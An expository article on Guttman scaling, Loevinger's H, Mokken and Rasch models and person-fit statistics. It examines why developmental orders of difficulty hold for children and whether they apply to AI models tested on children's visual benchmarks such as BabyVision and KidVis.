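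Guttman explained the idea of a cumulative order with a short statistics test in a chapter of Stouffer's *Measurement and Prediction* (1950). The test has three questions about a population of voters in which 60% are Democrats. The first is the probability that one voter picked at random is a Democrat, the second is the probability that two voters both are, and the third is the probability that at least three out of ten are. Guttman expected sociologists to produce only four of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers, so that anyone who got two questions right would have got the first two right.

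If everyone who passes a harder question also passes the easier ones, the pass rates alone determine the share of people with each pattern of answers. For example, if 80% answer the first question correctly, 40% the second and 10% the third, then 10% get all three right, 30% only the first two, 40% only the first, and 20% none.

Real answers are less tidy. Suppose six children take a test of six items, labelled a to f from easiest to hardest:

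| Respondent | a | b | c | d | e | f | Total | Pattern predicted from the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100000 |
| Child 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 110000 |
| Child 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 111000 |
| Child 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 111000 |
| Child 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 111000 |
| Child 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 111110 |

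Only Child 5 departs from the prediction, by failing item c and passing the harder item d.

### The coefficient of reproducibility

Guttman measured the fit by the share of answers that a researcher could reproduce from the totals:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − (wrongly predicted answers / all answers)

The six children gave 36 answers. Child 5's total predicts a pass on c and a failure on d, and both predictions are wrong, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/36 = 0.944.

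According to Hattie's *Methodology Review*, Guttman accepted 0.80 as a good enough approximation in 1944 but soon raised the figure to 0.90. The higher figure became the convention, although Guttman calls it arbitrary in his chapter in Stouffer.

The result also depends on how the researcher counts errors. Guttman divided each respondent's answers into predicted passes and predicted failures at the point that gave the fewest errors. For the pattern 1010, that point could be after the first item or after the third, with one error either way. *Stochastic Guttman Order*, a note in the newsletter *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, explains that later researchers removed this ambiguity by dividing the answers after as many items as the respondent passed. The calculation above follows their rule. Guttman's rule would count one error for Child 5 instead of two and give a coefficient of 0.972.

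A more serious objection is that very easy and very hard items inflate the coefficient. All six children passed item a and none passed item f, so those 12 answers could not have departed from the predicted order. Without these items, the coefficient falls from 0.944 to 1 − 2/24 = 0.917. A test developer could raise it by adding questions that every child can answer.

Guttman wrote that if 80% of respondents pass an item, its reproducibility can't be lower than 80%, whether or not the items form a scale. He therefore advised researchers to include items that about half the respondents pass, and to try out at least ten pass-or-fail items before trusting the result.

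Researchers can also compare the coefficient with the accuracy they would get without using the totals. Predicting the more common result on each item gets 29 of the six children's 36 answers right, or 0.81. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis* makes this comparison for ten people and five questions. The reproducibility is 0.90, compared with 0.60 from predicting the more common answer to each question, so using the totals eliminates three quarters of the errors.

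### Loevinger's H and Mokken's scale

The psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed an index in the 1940s that takes the difficulty of the items into account. It uses Guttman errors, which are pairs of items of which the respondent fails the easier and passes the harder. The researcher counts these errors and divides by the number expected if answers to different items were unrelated:

H = 1 − (observed Guttman errors / expected Guttman errors)

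A perfect cumulative order gives an H of 1, and unrelated items give an H of about 0.

*An Instructional Module on Mokken Scale Analysis* (Wind, 2017) calculates H for one pair of items taken by 268 students. Of these, 82 failed the easier item and 113 passed the harder one. If the two results were unrelated, 82 × 113 / 268 = 34.57 students would have done both. Only 16 did, so H is 1 − 16/34.57 = 0.54.

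For a whole test, the researcher adds up the errors over all pairs before dividing. The six children made one Guttman error, Child 5's failure on c and pass on d. The expected number comes from each item's failures and the passes on harder items:

- One child failed b, and the children passed harder items six times in all, so b contributes 1 × 6 / 6 = 1.
- Three children failed c, and there were three passes on harder items, so c contributes 3 × 3 / 6 = 1.5.
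- Four children failed d, and there was one pass on a harder item, so d contributes 4 × 1 / 6 = 0.67.

Item a contributes nothing because nobody failed it, and item e contributes nothing because nobody passed f. The expected number is therefore 19/6, or about 3.17, and H is 1 − 1/(19/6) = 0.68. Leaving out a and f would not change H, so a developer can't raise it by adding questions that every child can answer.

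In 1971 Robert Mokken built a probabilistic version of Guttman's method around H. It assumes that all the items measure one ability, that a respondent's chance of passing each item never falls as ability rises, and that only ability links a respondent's answers to different items. By the usual rules of thumb, an H from 0.3 to 0.4 indicates a weak scale, from 0.4 to 0.5 a medium scale, and 0.5 or more a strong one. Below 0.3, researchers treat the items as unscalable. Wind warns that these cutoffs come mainly from psychological questionnaires and may not mean the same for school tests.

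More familiar statistics can miss a cumulative order. In *Mokken Scale Analysis*, van Schuur (2003) invented data for 100 citizens whose answers about voting and party activities formed a perfect Guttman scale. He then applied principal component analysis, a common way to check whether items measure more than one thing. It split the six items into two groups, the three popular activities and the three unpopular ones.

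### Adding a model to the six children

Suppose an AI model takes the same six items and scores 000111. Its total is three, the same as for Children 3, 4 and 5. That total predicts 111000, which is wrong on all six items. The model makes nine Guttman errors, the most possible with a total of three, because it fails the three easiest items and passes the three hardest.

The tester has to keep the children's order of items for this comparison, because including the model gives items c and d three passes each among the seven respondents, and the totals no longer show which is harder.

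| Measure | Six children | Six children and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility, predicting from the total | 1 − 2/36 = 0.944 | 1 − 8/42 = 0.81 |
| Reproducibility, by Guttman's count | 1 − 1/36 = 0.972 | 1 − 4/42 = 0.905 |
| Loevinger's H | 1 − 1/(19/6) = 0.68 | 1 − 10/(73/7) = 0.04 |

H falls from the "strong" range almost to zero. The expected number of errors rises from 3.17 to 10.43, partly because someone has now failed item a and someone has passed item f. But the observed number rises from one to ten, so the seven respondents follow the order hardly better than chance.

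By Guttman's own count, however, the group still meets the 0.90 convention. His rule lets the tester treat the model either as a respondent who should have failed every item but passed three by luck, or as one who should have passed every item but slipped on three. Either reading gives only three errors, even though the model's pattern exactly reverses the order.

In a large group, H can also indicate a strong scale even if the scale is useless for one such respondent. Suppose 600 children take the test, 100 with each of the six patterns in the table. Adding one model that answers 000111 lowers H only from 0.68 to 0.66.

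### Why probabilistic models expect some errors

A method that allows no errors would reject nearly every real test. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that gives the chance of passing an item instead of a definite pass or failure:

P(pass) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ is the respondent's ability, δ is the item's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. The chance of passing is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

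The Guttman scale is an extreme case of this model. Van Schuur multiplies the difference θ − δ by a constant. As the constant grows, the curve steepens until a respondent passes every item below a certain difficulty and fails every item above it.

With ordinary item response curves, some Guttman errors are certain to occur. Suppose two items differ in difficulty by two units. Among respondents who pass exactly one of them, those who pass the easier item outnumber those who pass the harder one by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so about 12% make a Guttman error. This percentage is the same for weak and strong respondents because ability cancels out of the ratio. If the items are four units apart, it drops to about 2%.

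The same calculation works for whole patterns. Suppose items a to f are one unit apart and the answers follow the Rasch model exactly. Respondents with a total of three then have these patterns, among others:

| Pattern | Guttman errors | Share of respondents with a total of three |
|---|---|---|
| 111000 | 0 | 53% |
| 110100 | 1 | 20% |
| 000111 | 9 | about 1 in 15,000 |

Almost half of these respondents don't fit the predicted pattern, even though nothing is wrong with them or the test. Child 5's pattern is common, but the model's is so rare that a tester should doubt whether the scale applies to the model.

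Expected errors also make the 0.90 convention hard to interpret. In simulations described in Rasch Measurement Transactions' *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, answers that fit the Rasch model reached a reproducibility of 0.90 only if the respondents varied widely in ability. A good test could therefore fall below 0.90 when given to children of similar ability.

### Finding respondents that the scale does not describe

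Person-fit statistics measure how well one respondent's pattern fits the scale. The simplest is the number of Guttman errors, which is one for Child 5 and nine for the model.

A tester can also calculate H for each respondent by swapping the chart's rows and columns, so that respondents take the place of items. An error now occurs when the respondent with the lower total passes an item that the respondent with the higher total fails. Child 5 has two errors when compared with the other five children, where five are expected, so the child's H is 0.60. The model has 12 errors when compared with the six children, where 6.5 are expected, so its H is −0.85. Wind reports that several researchers recommend zero as the lowest acceptable value for a person.

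Deciding how many errors are too many is harder. In *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis*, Sijtsma and Van der Ark (2017) counted errors for 541 heart patients who had answered a personality questionnaire. A standard outlier rule should have flagged about two patients by chance, but it flagged 26. The rule assumes a symmetrical distribution, though, and a few patients had far more errors than the rest. After the researchers adjusted for this, no patient's pattern looked suspicious.

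To judge a pattern, a tester needs to know how far apart the items are in difficulty as well as their order. If items a to f were half a unit apart instead of one, about 1 in 350 respondents with a total of three would answer 000111. That is still unusual, but a large school district would have several such children.

Person fit doesn't reveal the cause of a strange pattern. A child who copied the last three answers from a neighbour would have the same pattern as the model. A tester can at least give a model each item many times in different wordings to see whether the failures were slips.

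Sijtsma and Van der Ark advise analysing the data with and without the outliers, and consider removing them justified if a few respondents greatly change the result. Removing the model from the group of seven would bring H back to 0.68. The scale would then work for the children again, but the tester would have no basis for placing the model on it.

### Ranking respondents and ordering items

Counting Guttman errors against a respondent makes sense only if the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, a property psychometricians call invariant item ordering. For pass-or-fail items, this means that respondents at every level of ability are at least as likely to pass an easier item as a harder one.

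People often confuse invariant item ordering with a weaker property, that higher total scores indicate higher ability. Mokken's three assumptions are enough to justify ranking respondents by total score. Koopman, Zijlstra and Van der Ark list invariant item ordering as a separate, fourth assumption in *Assumptions and Properties of Two-Level Nonparametric Item Response Theory Models*.

Two imaginary items show the difference. One asks respondents to count the dots in a picture, and the other to solve an equation. The respondents fall into three ability groups of equal size.

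| Ability group | Pass rate, counting dots | Pass rate, solving the equation | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Middle | 80% | 50% | 1.30 |
| High | 90% | 95% | 1.85 |
| All respondents | 63% | 50% | 1.13 |

Both items' pass rates rise with ability, so the average total score ranks the groups correctly. But the two curves of pass rate against ability cross between the middle and high groups. Counting dots is easier than the other item for most respondents but harder for the most able.

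If ability is the only link between the two answers, 9.5% of respondents in the high group solve the equation but fail to count the dots, while 4.5% do the opposite. The first pattern counts as a Guttman error, even though it is the more common of the two and matches the order of difficulty within that group.

The crossing can't be detected from H. Over all three groups, 7.8% of respondents make a Guttman error, compared with the 18.3% expected if the items were unrelated. H is therefore 0.57, high enough for the items to count as a strong scale. Sijtsma and Van der Ark note more generally that items can have the same H whether or not their curves cross.

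Sijtsma and Van der Ark looked at recent articles that used Mokken's method and found that 97% reported coefficients such as H, but only 22% reported a test of invariant item ordering. Examiners rely on this property when they skip easy items in a child's intelligence test or stop after several failures. Ligtvoet (2010), in *Essays on Invariant Item Ordering*, notes that test developers often assume, without checking, that the average order of difficulty holds for each child.

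To check whether two items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, a researcher can group respondents by their total scores on the remaining items and compare the two items' pass rates in each group. If one item is easier in some groups and harder in others, by more than chance would explain, the order is not the same for everyone. Bouwmeester and Sijtsma (2006), in *Constructing a Transitive Reasoning Test for 6- to 13-Year-Old Children*, gave 615 elementary school children a set of tasks such as "A is longer than B, B is longer than C, so which is longer, A or C?" They found evidence that the tasks had the same order of difficulty across the children, although two tasks that only resembled transitive reasoning did not fit.

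The order of items is much harder to establish for long tests. Ligtvoet concluded that with realistic sample sizes, researchers can confirm a strict order, with no ties at any level of ability, for at most six items. They would also need many respondents of very low or very high ability, who are the hardest to find.

Even when the order is confirmed, passing a hard item only makes passing an easier one likely, and the likelihood depends on the difference in difficulty between them. Under the Rasch model, the order of items is the same for everyone, but respondents still sometimes pass a harder item and fail an easier one (a Guttman error).

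### A new kind of respondent needs a new test

Guttman stressed that items can form a scale in one population and not in another. Questions about satisfaction with Army life formed a scale for combat units of the Air Force, but not for men in its technical schools. He thought camp life differed too much between the two groups for the questions to mean the same thing in both.

He concluded from such cases that if the items scale for one population but not for the other, researchers can't rank one group above the other on the scale, because the groups differ in kind rather than in degree. By this strict standard, a tester who gives the model with the pattern 000111 "the level of a seven-year-old" is comparing respondents whom the scale can't compare, because their equal totals don't measure the same thing.

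According to Guttman, an order that holds for a broad sample of children should also hold for the main groups within it. That gives a tester some reason to trust the scale for a child from a school outside the study, but not for an AI model, because no publisher includes AI models in the sample.

To place a model on a children's scale, a tester has to give it every item, including the easy ones an examiner would skip with a child, and then check its person fit. A good fit shows that the model kept the children's order on these items. If the fit is bad, models might still share a different order. Finding out requires answers from many models, and some researchers have begun to fit cumulative scales to such answers. Others calculate a consistency score, which is the probability that a model answers the easier question of a pair correctly when it has answered the harder one correctly.

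A perfect scale for children can also come from items that test different abilities. Hattie describes a test of ten different abilities, with one item suited to each grade from first to tenth. If one average child from each grade takes it, the answers will very probably form a perfect triangle, because the tenth-grader has been through all the earlier grades and the first-grader has not. Critics used this example to argue that a perfect scale need not measure a single ability. Hattie replies that the items do have something in common, which could be called development. An AI model that has not developed in the same way could pass any combination of the ten items.

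## Why the order roughly holds for children

Children who pass harder items usually pass the easier ones too, partly because of how children develop and partly because of how testers choose their samples and items. Those choices could produce a regular scale even if the abilities behind the items were unrelated.

### Skills that contain other skills

Some hard tasks include an easier one as a step. Dividing 952 by 17 on paper requires subtraction, so a child who gets the answer that way can subtract. Movement has similar cases. Infants typically hold the crawl position, on hands and knees with straight arms, in the seventh month and start to crawl in the eighth or ninth, according to *Crawl Position Depends on Specific Earlier Motor Skills*.

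The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought reasoning develops in a fixed order of stages. Many of his tasks test conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape changes. An examiner rolls a ball of clay into a sausage and asks whether there is still as much clay, whether it weighs the same and whether it takes up as much room. Lawrence Kohlberg, who extended Piaget's theory, argued that the order of such stages must depend on "a logical analysis of the concept itself". If he was right, the order should be the same for everyone.

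*Cognitive Development in Retarded and Nonretarded Persons* (Weisz and Zigler, 1979) reviews the evidence from Piaget's tasks. In the early 1940s, Piaget's colleague Bärbel Inhelder interviewed 159 people whom Swiss education officials had labelled as having an intellectual disability. By Piaget's account, none of them understood conservation of weight without understanding conservation of substance, and none understood conservation of volume without understanding both.

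A later experiment, by Thomas Achenbach in 1969, makes it less certain that the order comes from the concepts themselves. He tested conservation of length, area and volume with tasks that needed no counting, adding or complicated language. In one, an optical illusion made a metal rod look longer, and the child had to say whether it would still fit its old groove. Achenbach found no consistent difference in difficulty among the three properties, in children with or without intellectual disability. Weisz and Zigler conclude that some of the orders found in other studies may reflect other demands of the tasks.

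### Bodies that mature on a similar timetable

The *WHO Motor Development Study* followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States from the age of four months. Fieldworkers visited monthly in the first year and every two months in the second. They looked for six milestones: sitting without support, crawling on hands and knees, standing with help, walking with help, standing alone and walking alone.

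About 90% of the children in a WHO study reached five of the motor milestones in the same order. This agreement across five countries suggests that physical growth largely determines the order, although *Assessment of gross motor development in the WHO Multicentre Growth Reference Study* explains that all the children came from affluent families.

Crawling usually comes before walking, but walking doesn't require it, so a toddler who walks may never have passed the "easier" item. The children who crawled started between 5.2 and 13.5 months, and 4.3% of the sample never crawled on hands and knees. Some infants shuffle on their bottoms or roll instead, according to Healthed's *Babies almost all try crawling*. Some developmental checklists have dropped crawling, partly because it varies between cultures, as *Can Clinical Assessment of Postural Control Explain Locomotive Body Function* reports.

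Children who develop more slowly can still develop in the same order. Dante Cicchetti and Alan Sroufe followed infants with Down syndrome from four to 18 months and recorded what made them laugh. Like other infants, they laughed first at tickling and loud noises, and later at subtler things, such as their mother sucking on the baby's bottle. They reached each step months later than other infants.

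### Lessons in a common order

Fractions depend on counting, so schools teach counting first. But much of the order in a curriculum is conventional. A school could teach the water cycle before or after the planets. Once most schools pick the same order, children's results will follow it, and so will a scale built from those results.

Children also learn from the people who look after them. In 1941 Theodora Abel asked 74 girls and young women in an institution about stories of wrongdoing. Those with higher mental ages were less likely to insist on an eye for an eye, as Piaget's theory predicts. But about 82% of both the higher and the lower group believed that punishment inevitably follows a misdeed, a belief that had declined with maturity in some other samples. Abel blamed the institution, which controlled its residents by threatening them with inevitable punishment. By her explanation,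 this unusual teaching delayed one expected change in moral judgment without delaying the other.

### Abilities that strengthen each other

A child who is good at vocabulary also tends to be good at puzzles, which components and curricula can't easily explain. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), by the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues, proposes an explanation called mutualism, in which abilities start out separate but growth in one helps the others grow. A child who reads well learns more from a science book, and knowing some science makes the next book easier to read.

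In the model, each ability has a limit that it would reach by itself. When growth stops, its level is that limit plus the help it gets from the other abilities:

x(i) = K(i) + sum over the other abilities of M(i,j) × x(j)

Here x(i) is the final level of ability i, K(i) is its own limit, and M(i,j) is how strongly ability j helps ability i.

Suppose a child's limits are 10 for reading and 4 for arithmetic, and each ability helps the other with a strength of 0.5. The child ends up at 16 in reading, which is 10 plus half of 12, and at 12 in arithmetic, which is 4 plus half of 16. Reading is then only a third higher than arithmetic, whereas it would have been two and a half times as high without the help.

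The same process links abilities across a group of children. If the two limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, a strength of 0.5 still produces a correlation of 0.8 between the final levels. Most children who pass hard reading items will then pass easy arithmetic items too.

The model shows that mutual help could produce these correlations, but the correlations alone can't confirm that it does, because a single general ability behind all the tasks would also produce them.

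### Samples that mix ages

Mixing children of different ages in one sample is enough to produce some cumulative order. In an imaginary example, 100 four-year-olds and 100 eight-year-olds answer two items, and within each age group, passing one item is unrelated to passing the other.

| | Four-year-olds | Eight-year-olds | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the easier item | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Pass the harder item | 10 | 80 | 90 |
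| Fail the easier, pass the harder | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Same, expected if the items were unrelated | 5 | 4 | 24.75 |
| Loevinger's H | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Neither age group has any cumulative order, but the combined sample has an H of 0.64, which is high enough to count as a strong scale. This is entirely because eight-year-olds do better on both items.

Real scales show traces of this effect. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of theory of mind, the understanding of what other people want, think and feel. It has five tasks, from easiest to hardest:

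- Diverse desires: two people can want different things.
- Diverse beliefs: two people can believe different things.
- Knowledge access: someone who hasn't looked inside a box doesn't know what is in it.
- False belief: someone can be wrong about what a misleading container holds.
- Hidden emotion: someone can feel one thing and show another.

In *The Mind Behind the Message*, Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter (2012) added a sixth task about sarcasm, in which a girl at a rained-out picnic says "It's a lovely day for a picnic". They gave all six tasks to 68 typically developing Australian children, and 59 (87%) fitted the predicted order perfectly. The coefficient of reproducibility was 0.98.

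The children were 3 to 11 years old. Peterson and colleagues included the younger ones partly because a wide range of ages suits Guttman scaling. All 29 of the oldest children passed the first four tasks, so only the last two could have produced a Guttman error in that group. When the researchers dropped the two easiest tasks, 65 of the 68 children still fit the order, but that analysis also mixed all the ages.

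*The validity and scalability of the theory-of-mind scale with toddlers* (2014) describes less consistent results from a narrower group, 68 children aged two to five. Wellman and Liu's five tasks fitted a Rasch scale, which allows for some errors, but not a Guttman scale.

### Items that testers keep or drop

Discarding tasks that don't get easier with age, as Binet did, can turn a poor scale into a strong one. Suppose a tester adds a third item to the two in the table and asks children to tell a hen from a cockerel. Half of the four-year-olds and half of the eight-year-olds pass, because knowing the difference depends mainly on whether the family keeps chickens. Adding this item lowers H from 0.64, which is strong by the usual rule of thumb, to 0.16, which is too low for the items to form a scale.

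Dropping such items makes sense in a test of growth, since an item that age doesn't affect can't be used to distinguish younger children from older ones. But the children still differ in what they know about hens. The regular order describes the items testers kept, and a tester who cites it as evidence about everything children can do overlooks the items that were dropped.

Researchers chose the items on the developmental scales too. Peterson and colleagues describe Wellman and Liu's tasks as a small set of "representative but strictly scalable" ones, and acknowledge that any number of other tasks could measure the same understanding. The WHO researchers picked six milestones on the way to walking that were easy to assess. If they had included waving goodbye or stacking blocks, they might have found that the order varied more from child to child.

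Scoring and procedure can also help the order hold. In a 1977 study, Sally Rogers gave Piaget's tasks for infants to 40 children with profound intellectual disability. The separate tasks on space didn't all form a good scale, but they did when a child got credit for a whole stage by passing any one of its tasks. In *Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben*, a German replication of Wellman and Liu's scale with 107 children, the tasks fit the scale better when examiners gave them in order of difficulty than in mixed order.

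Ellin Kofsky's *A Scalogram Study of Classificatory Development* (1966) used tasks drawn from Piaget and Inhelder's theory of how children learn to sort things into classes. One of the harder ideas is that a class is larger than any part of it. Many young children shown a bunch of primulas and other flowers will say that there are more primulas than flowers. The tasks came out in roughly the predicted order of difficulty, and older children passed more of them, but individual children often mastered them in a different order.

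### Children who take the steps in another order

Autistic children are the best-documented exception. Peterson, Wellman and Liu reported it in a 2005 study of 145 children aged three to 13, which Nursery World's *Steps in theory-of-mind development for children with deafness or autism* summarises. Deaf children who learned to sign late were about as delayed as autistic children, but they took the theory-of-mind steps in the usual order. The autistic children took the later steps in a different order.

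The 2012 study found the same difference in a largely new sample. Of 44 autistic children, 35 fitted an order in which hidden emotion comes before false belief. The published pass rates also show how many children in each group passed only one of these two tasks:

| Group | Children | Passed false belief only | Passed hidden emotion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 68 | 15 | 1 |
| Deaf | 31 | 10 | 0 |
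| Autistic | 44 | 5 | 9 |

This sample is weak evidence for a fixed reverse order, because the majority is only nine to five. It is better evidence that the two tasks are less closely linked in autistic children. With false belief as the easier item, H for the pair is 0.90 among the typically developing children and 0.31 among the autistic children.

The order can also differ between countries. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 in the United States and Australia and found a common sequence with some cultural differences. Children in Iran and China tend to understand knowledge access before diverse beliefs, while Australian and American children do the reverse. *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* links the Iranian order to a culture that values respecting parents, avoiding disputes and acquiring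 knowledge.

Iranian and Australian children mastered the tasks at the same overall rate, but in a different order. A child in Tehran who has passed two tasks has probably passed diverse desires and knowledge access, while a child in Sydney who has passed two has probably passed diverse desires and diverse beliefs. A table of age equivalents would give both children the same age.

Some genetic conditions produce an uneven pattern of abilities that people with the condition tend to share. *Choices, challenges, and constraints* (Russo, Kaplan-Kahn et al., 2021) points out that people with Williams syndrome tend to be stronger in language than in nonverbal tasks, while people with Down syndrome tend to show the opposite. A person with Williams syndrome and a person with Down syndrome can therefore have the same IQ but pass quite different items.

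Savants are the most extreme human exceptions to this order. They have a developmental disability, often autism, and one ability far above the rest. A savant may be able to name the weekday of any date in the last century and still need help to pay for groceries. No scale with a single order of difficulty can describe such a person. Savants are so rare, though, that they hardly affect the statistics of a large sample.

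### Intellectual disability and the usual sequence

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether children with intellectual disability pass through the usual sequence more slowly or follow a different one. Under the first view, which Weisz and Zigler call the similar sequence hypothesis, these children go through the same stages in the same order and differ only in their speed and the level at which they stop. Zigler excluded people with brain injuries or genetic conditions from his version, while Kohlberg's reasoning applied to everyone.

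Weisz and Zigler found 31 relevant studies, and most of the evidence supported the hypothesis. Three of the studies followed the same children over time. The other 28 compared groups at different levels or ranked tasks by difficulty. Only four of those 28 contained a contrary finding, and each was minor.

Mary Woodward tested 65 children and adolescents who scored below the two-year level on an intelligence test. With one doubtful task left out, 59 of them had passed every item below their highest stage. Caroline Lister gave six kinds of conservation task to 115 pupils in Britain, and only six pupils gave answers that broke the order. But Lister had worked out that order from the same pupils' answers, and parts of it differed from earlier findings with other children.

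The evidence is weaker for individual children than for groups. Many studies reported only average scores, which can follow the expected order even if many children don't. The samples also tended to mix people of very different ages and abilities, which produces some order by itself.

One of the studies that followed children over time found individual exceptions. Researchers tested 49 young children every month on finding hidden objects. Thirty-nine progressed or held steady, but the other ten had scores that rose and fell from month to month, some by three or four steps on a ten-step scale. Most of these ten had abnormal brain waves or a history of seizures. They may have developed in an unusual order or had trouble keeping their attention on an object that had just disappeared.

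A larger study in Philadelphia gave 29 reasoning tasks to 75 pupils with intellectual disability and 75 without, and found the mental age at which half of each group passed each task. Weisz and Zigler calculated a correlation of 0.63 between the two groups' rankings of the tasks, where 1 would mean the same order. The rankings were clearly similar, but a good many tasks could still have held different places in each. Part of the difference may come from crude measurement, since the mental ages were in whole years.

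*On the difficulty of relational concepts among participants with Down syndrome* (Facon, Magis and Courbois, 2012) compared how hard people with and without intellectual disability found words for relations, such as "between". It checked whether each word was unusually hard for one group after accounting for the groups' overall results. Comparisons of this kind have found few relational words that were unusually hard for either group when both had a similar nonverbal level.

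### Giving an adult a mental age

Many disabled people and their families object to describing a disabled adult as "mentally six", though the similar sequence hypothesis can make the phrase seem reasonable. A 30-year-old woman described this way has an adult's body and 30 years of memories, and she may want a job, a partner and a home of her own. If people think of her as a six-year-old, they are likely to talk down to her and make her decisions for her. The label may also understate her skills, because she may cook dinner and take the bus to work every day, which few six-year-olds could do.

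Russo and colleagues defend mental age for a narrower purpose. In the 1960s, many researchers compared people who had an intellectual disability with others of the same actual age. They found lower scores on whichever ability they studied, such as attention or memory, and concluded that it was the underlying defect. Comparing people of the same mental age instead shows whether attention, for example, is weaker than a person's general level would predict.

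Russo and colleagues cite research on children with fetal alcohol syndrome and related conditions, whose attention seemed to match their mental age. Parents, teachers and psychologists had seen an attention deficit because they expected the level of attention usual for the children's actual age. A teacher who knows this might shorten lessons before looking for a separate disorder.

Mental age works much less well for adults, as Thurstone argued. In an example from Russo and colleagues, a 50-year-old with an IQ of 50 has a mental age of 25 (50 × 50 / 100), but nobody would expect that person to have the memory of a typical 25-year-old.

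Children matched on mental age soon stop matching if their IQs differ. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 60 has a mental age of six, the same as a typical six-year-old. A year later, if their IQs haven't changed, the older child has a mental age of 6.6 and the younger child has a mental age of 7.

The defence therefore holds best for children and for comparisons of a single ability. It doesn't justify describing an adult as a child overall. People who support the 30-year-old woman need to know whether she can count her change or read a timetable, and they can write that down without mentioning an age.

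### What another learner would need

The causes of the order don't all carry over to a new kind of learner in the same way:

| Cause | Source | When the order would carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks contain easier ones | The tasks and how children solve them | The learner solves the hard task by the same steps |
| Bodies and brains mature | Children | The learner matures on a similar timetable |
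| Schools and families teach in sequence | Children's upbringing | The learner has the same lessons in the same order, and keeps what it learned early |
| Abilities help each other | Children | Progress in one ability raises the learner's others about as much as it does in children |
| The sample mixes ages | Test construction | Never from this cause alone, because it describes a group |
| Testers keep items that rise with age | Test construction | Only if the same items also rise together in the learner |

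A learner that shares only the first of these with children will still keep part of the order, because it will pass an easier item whenever it passes a harder one that includes it. For example, someone who solves 3x + 7 = 25 step by step has to subtract 7 from 25. But solving the equation doesn't involve following one of two crossing lines to its end, so for that pair of items the order would have to come from something else the learner shares with children.

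## How models do on tasks ordered by children's age and school grade

Following a line through several crossings is one of the 22 puzzle types in BabyVision, the picture benchmark on which most leading models did worse than the average three-year-old in January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 83% of these line puzzles and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 56%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 got none right.

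### Puzzles that children can solve

BabyVision has 388 questions, each with its own picture. Chen and colleagues chose puzzle types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They searched the internet for similar pictures and threw out any that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on each answer. About a third of the questions are multiple choice and the rest require a short answer, so a model gains little by guessing.

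Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered the whole set and got 94.1% right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best model at 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. The best open model, one that anyone can download, got 22.2%.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of illustrated college-level questions from 30 academic disciplines, so it did far better on questions for students than on puzzles for children. Part of the gap arises because some MMMU questions can be answered without the pictures. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU with no pictures. Someone who knows anatomy can often answer a question without the diagram, but finding where a particular line ends requires seeing it.

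The models also disagreed with each other about which puzzles were easy:

| Type of puzzle (% correct) | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a line through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
| Find the one that differs | 87.5 | 56.3 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Connect the ends of tangled lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
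| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Find the identical figures | 80 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Gemini scored 28 points higher than GPT-5.2 at following a line but 18 points lower at connecting tangled lines, although both tasks involve tracing lines by eye. A reader could not predict this jagged profile from the total score.

A second benchmark, *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares models with slightly older children. It has 50 multiple-choice questions for each of ten tasks, such as reading a clock, finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid, and counting an animal's legs. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5 averaged 67.33, the highest of 20 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 65.51. Every open model scored below 40.

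Some of the animals in the pictures have an extra leg. When shown a five-legged cat, models often answered that it had four legs.

Wang and colleagues combined the ten tasks into scores for six abilities. GPT-5's scores ranged from 48 for visual tracking to 82 for visual memory, while the children's ranged only from 93.8 to 96.4, partly because the questions were too easy for them. Since the children got almost everything right, their results can't show which abilities they find harder. KidVis therefore shows that GPT-5's abilities are uneven, but not whether they reverse the children's order of difficulty.

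### The children behind the age labels

Chen and colleagues tested 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. The children took BabyVision-Mini, a short version with 20 questions, in one 45-minute class period. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model that consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

A gap of 20 percentage points on a 20-question test is a difference of four questions. Suppose a model can solve half of all puzzles of this kind. If a tester picks 20 at random, the model will get between 6 and 14 right (30% to 70%) about 96% of the time. A different choice of questions could therefore have changed Gemini's score by as much as the gap between it and the six-year-olds, although the children's scores would have changed too.

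Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds can solve such tasks effortlessly. Their pilot doesn't quite support this, because the average three-year-old scored lower than Gemini, which was far from perfect. Some puzzle types in the full set are hard even for adults, who got only 77.8% right on puzzles about how a cube unfolds.

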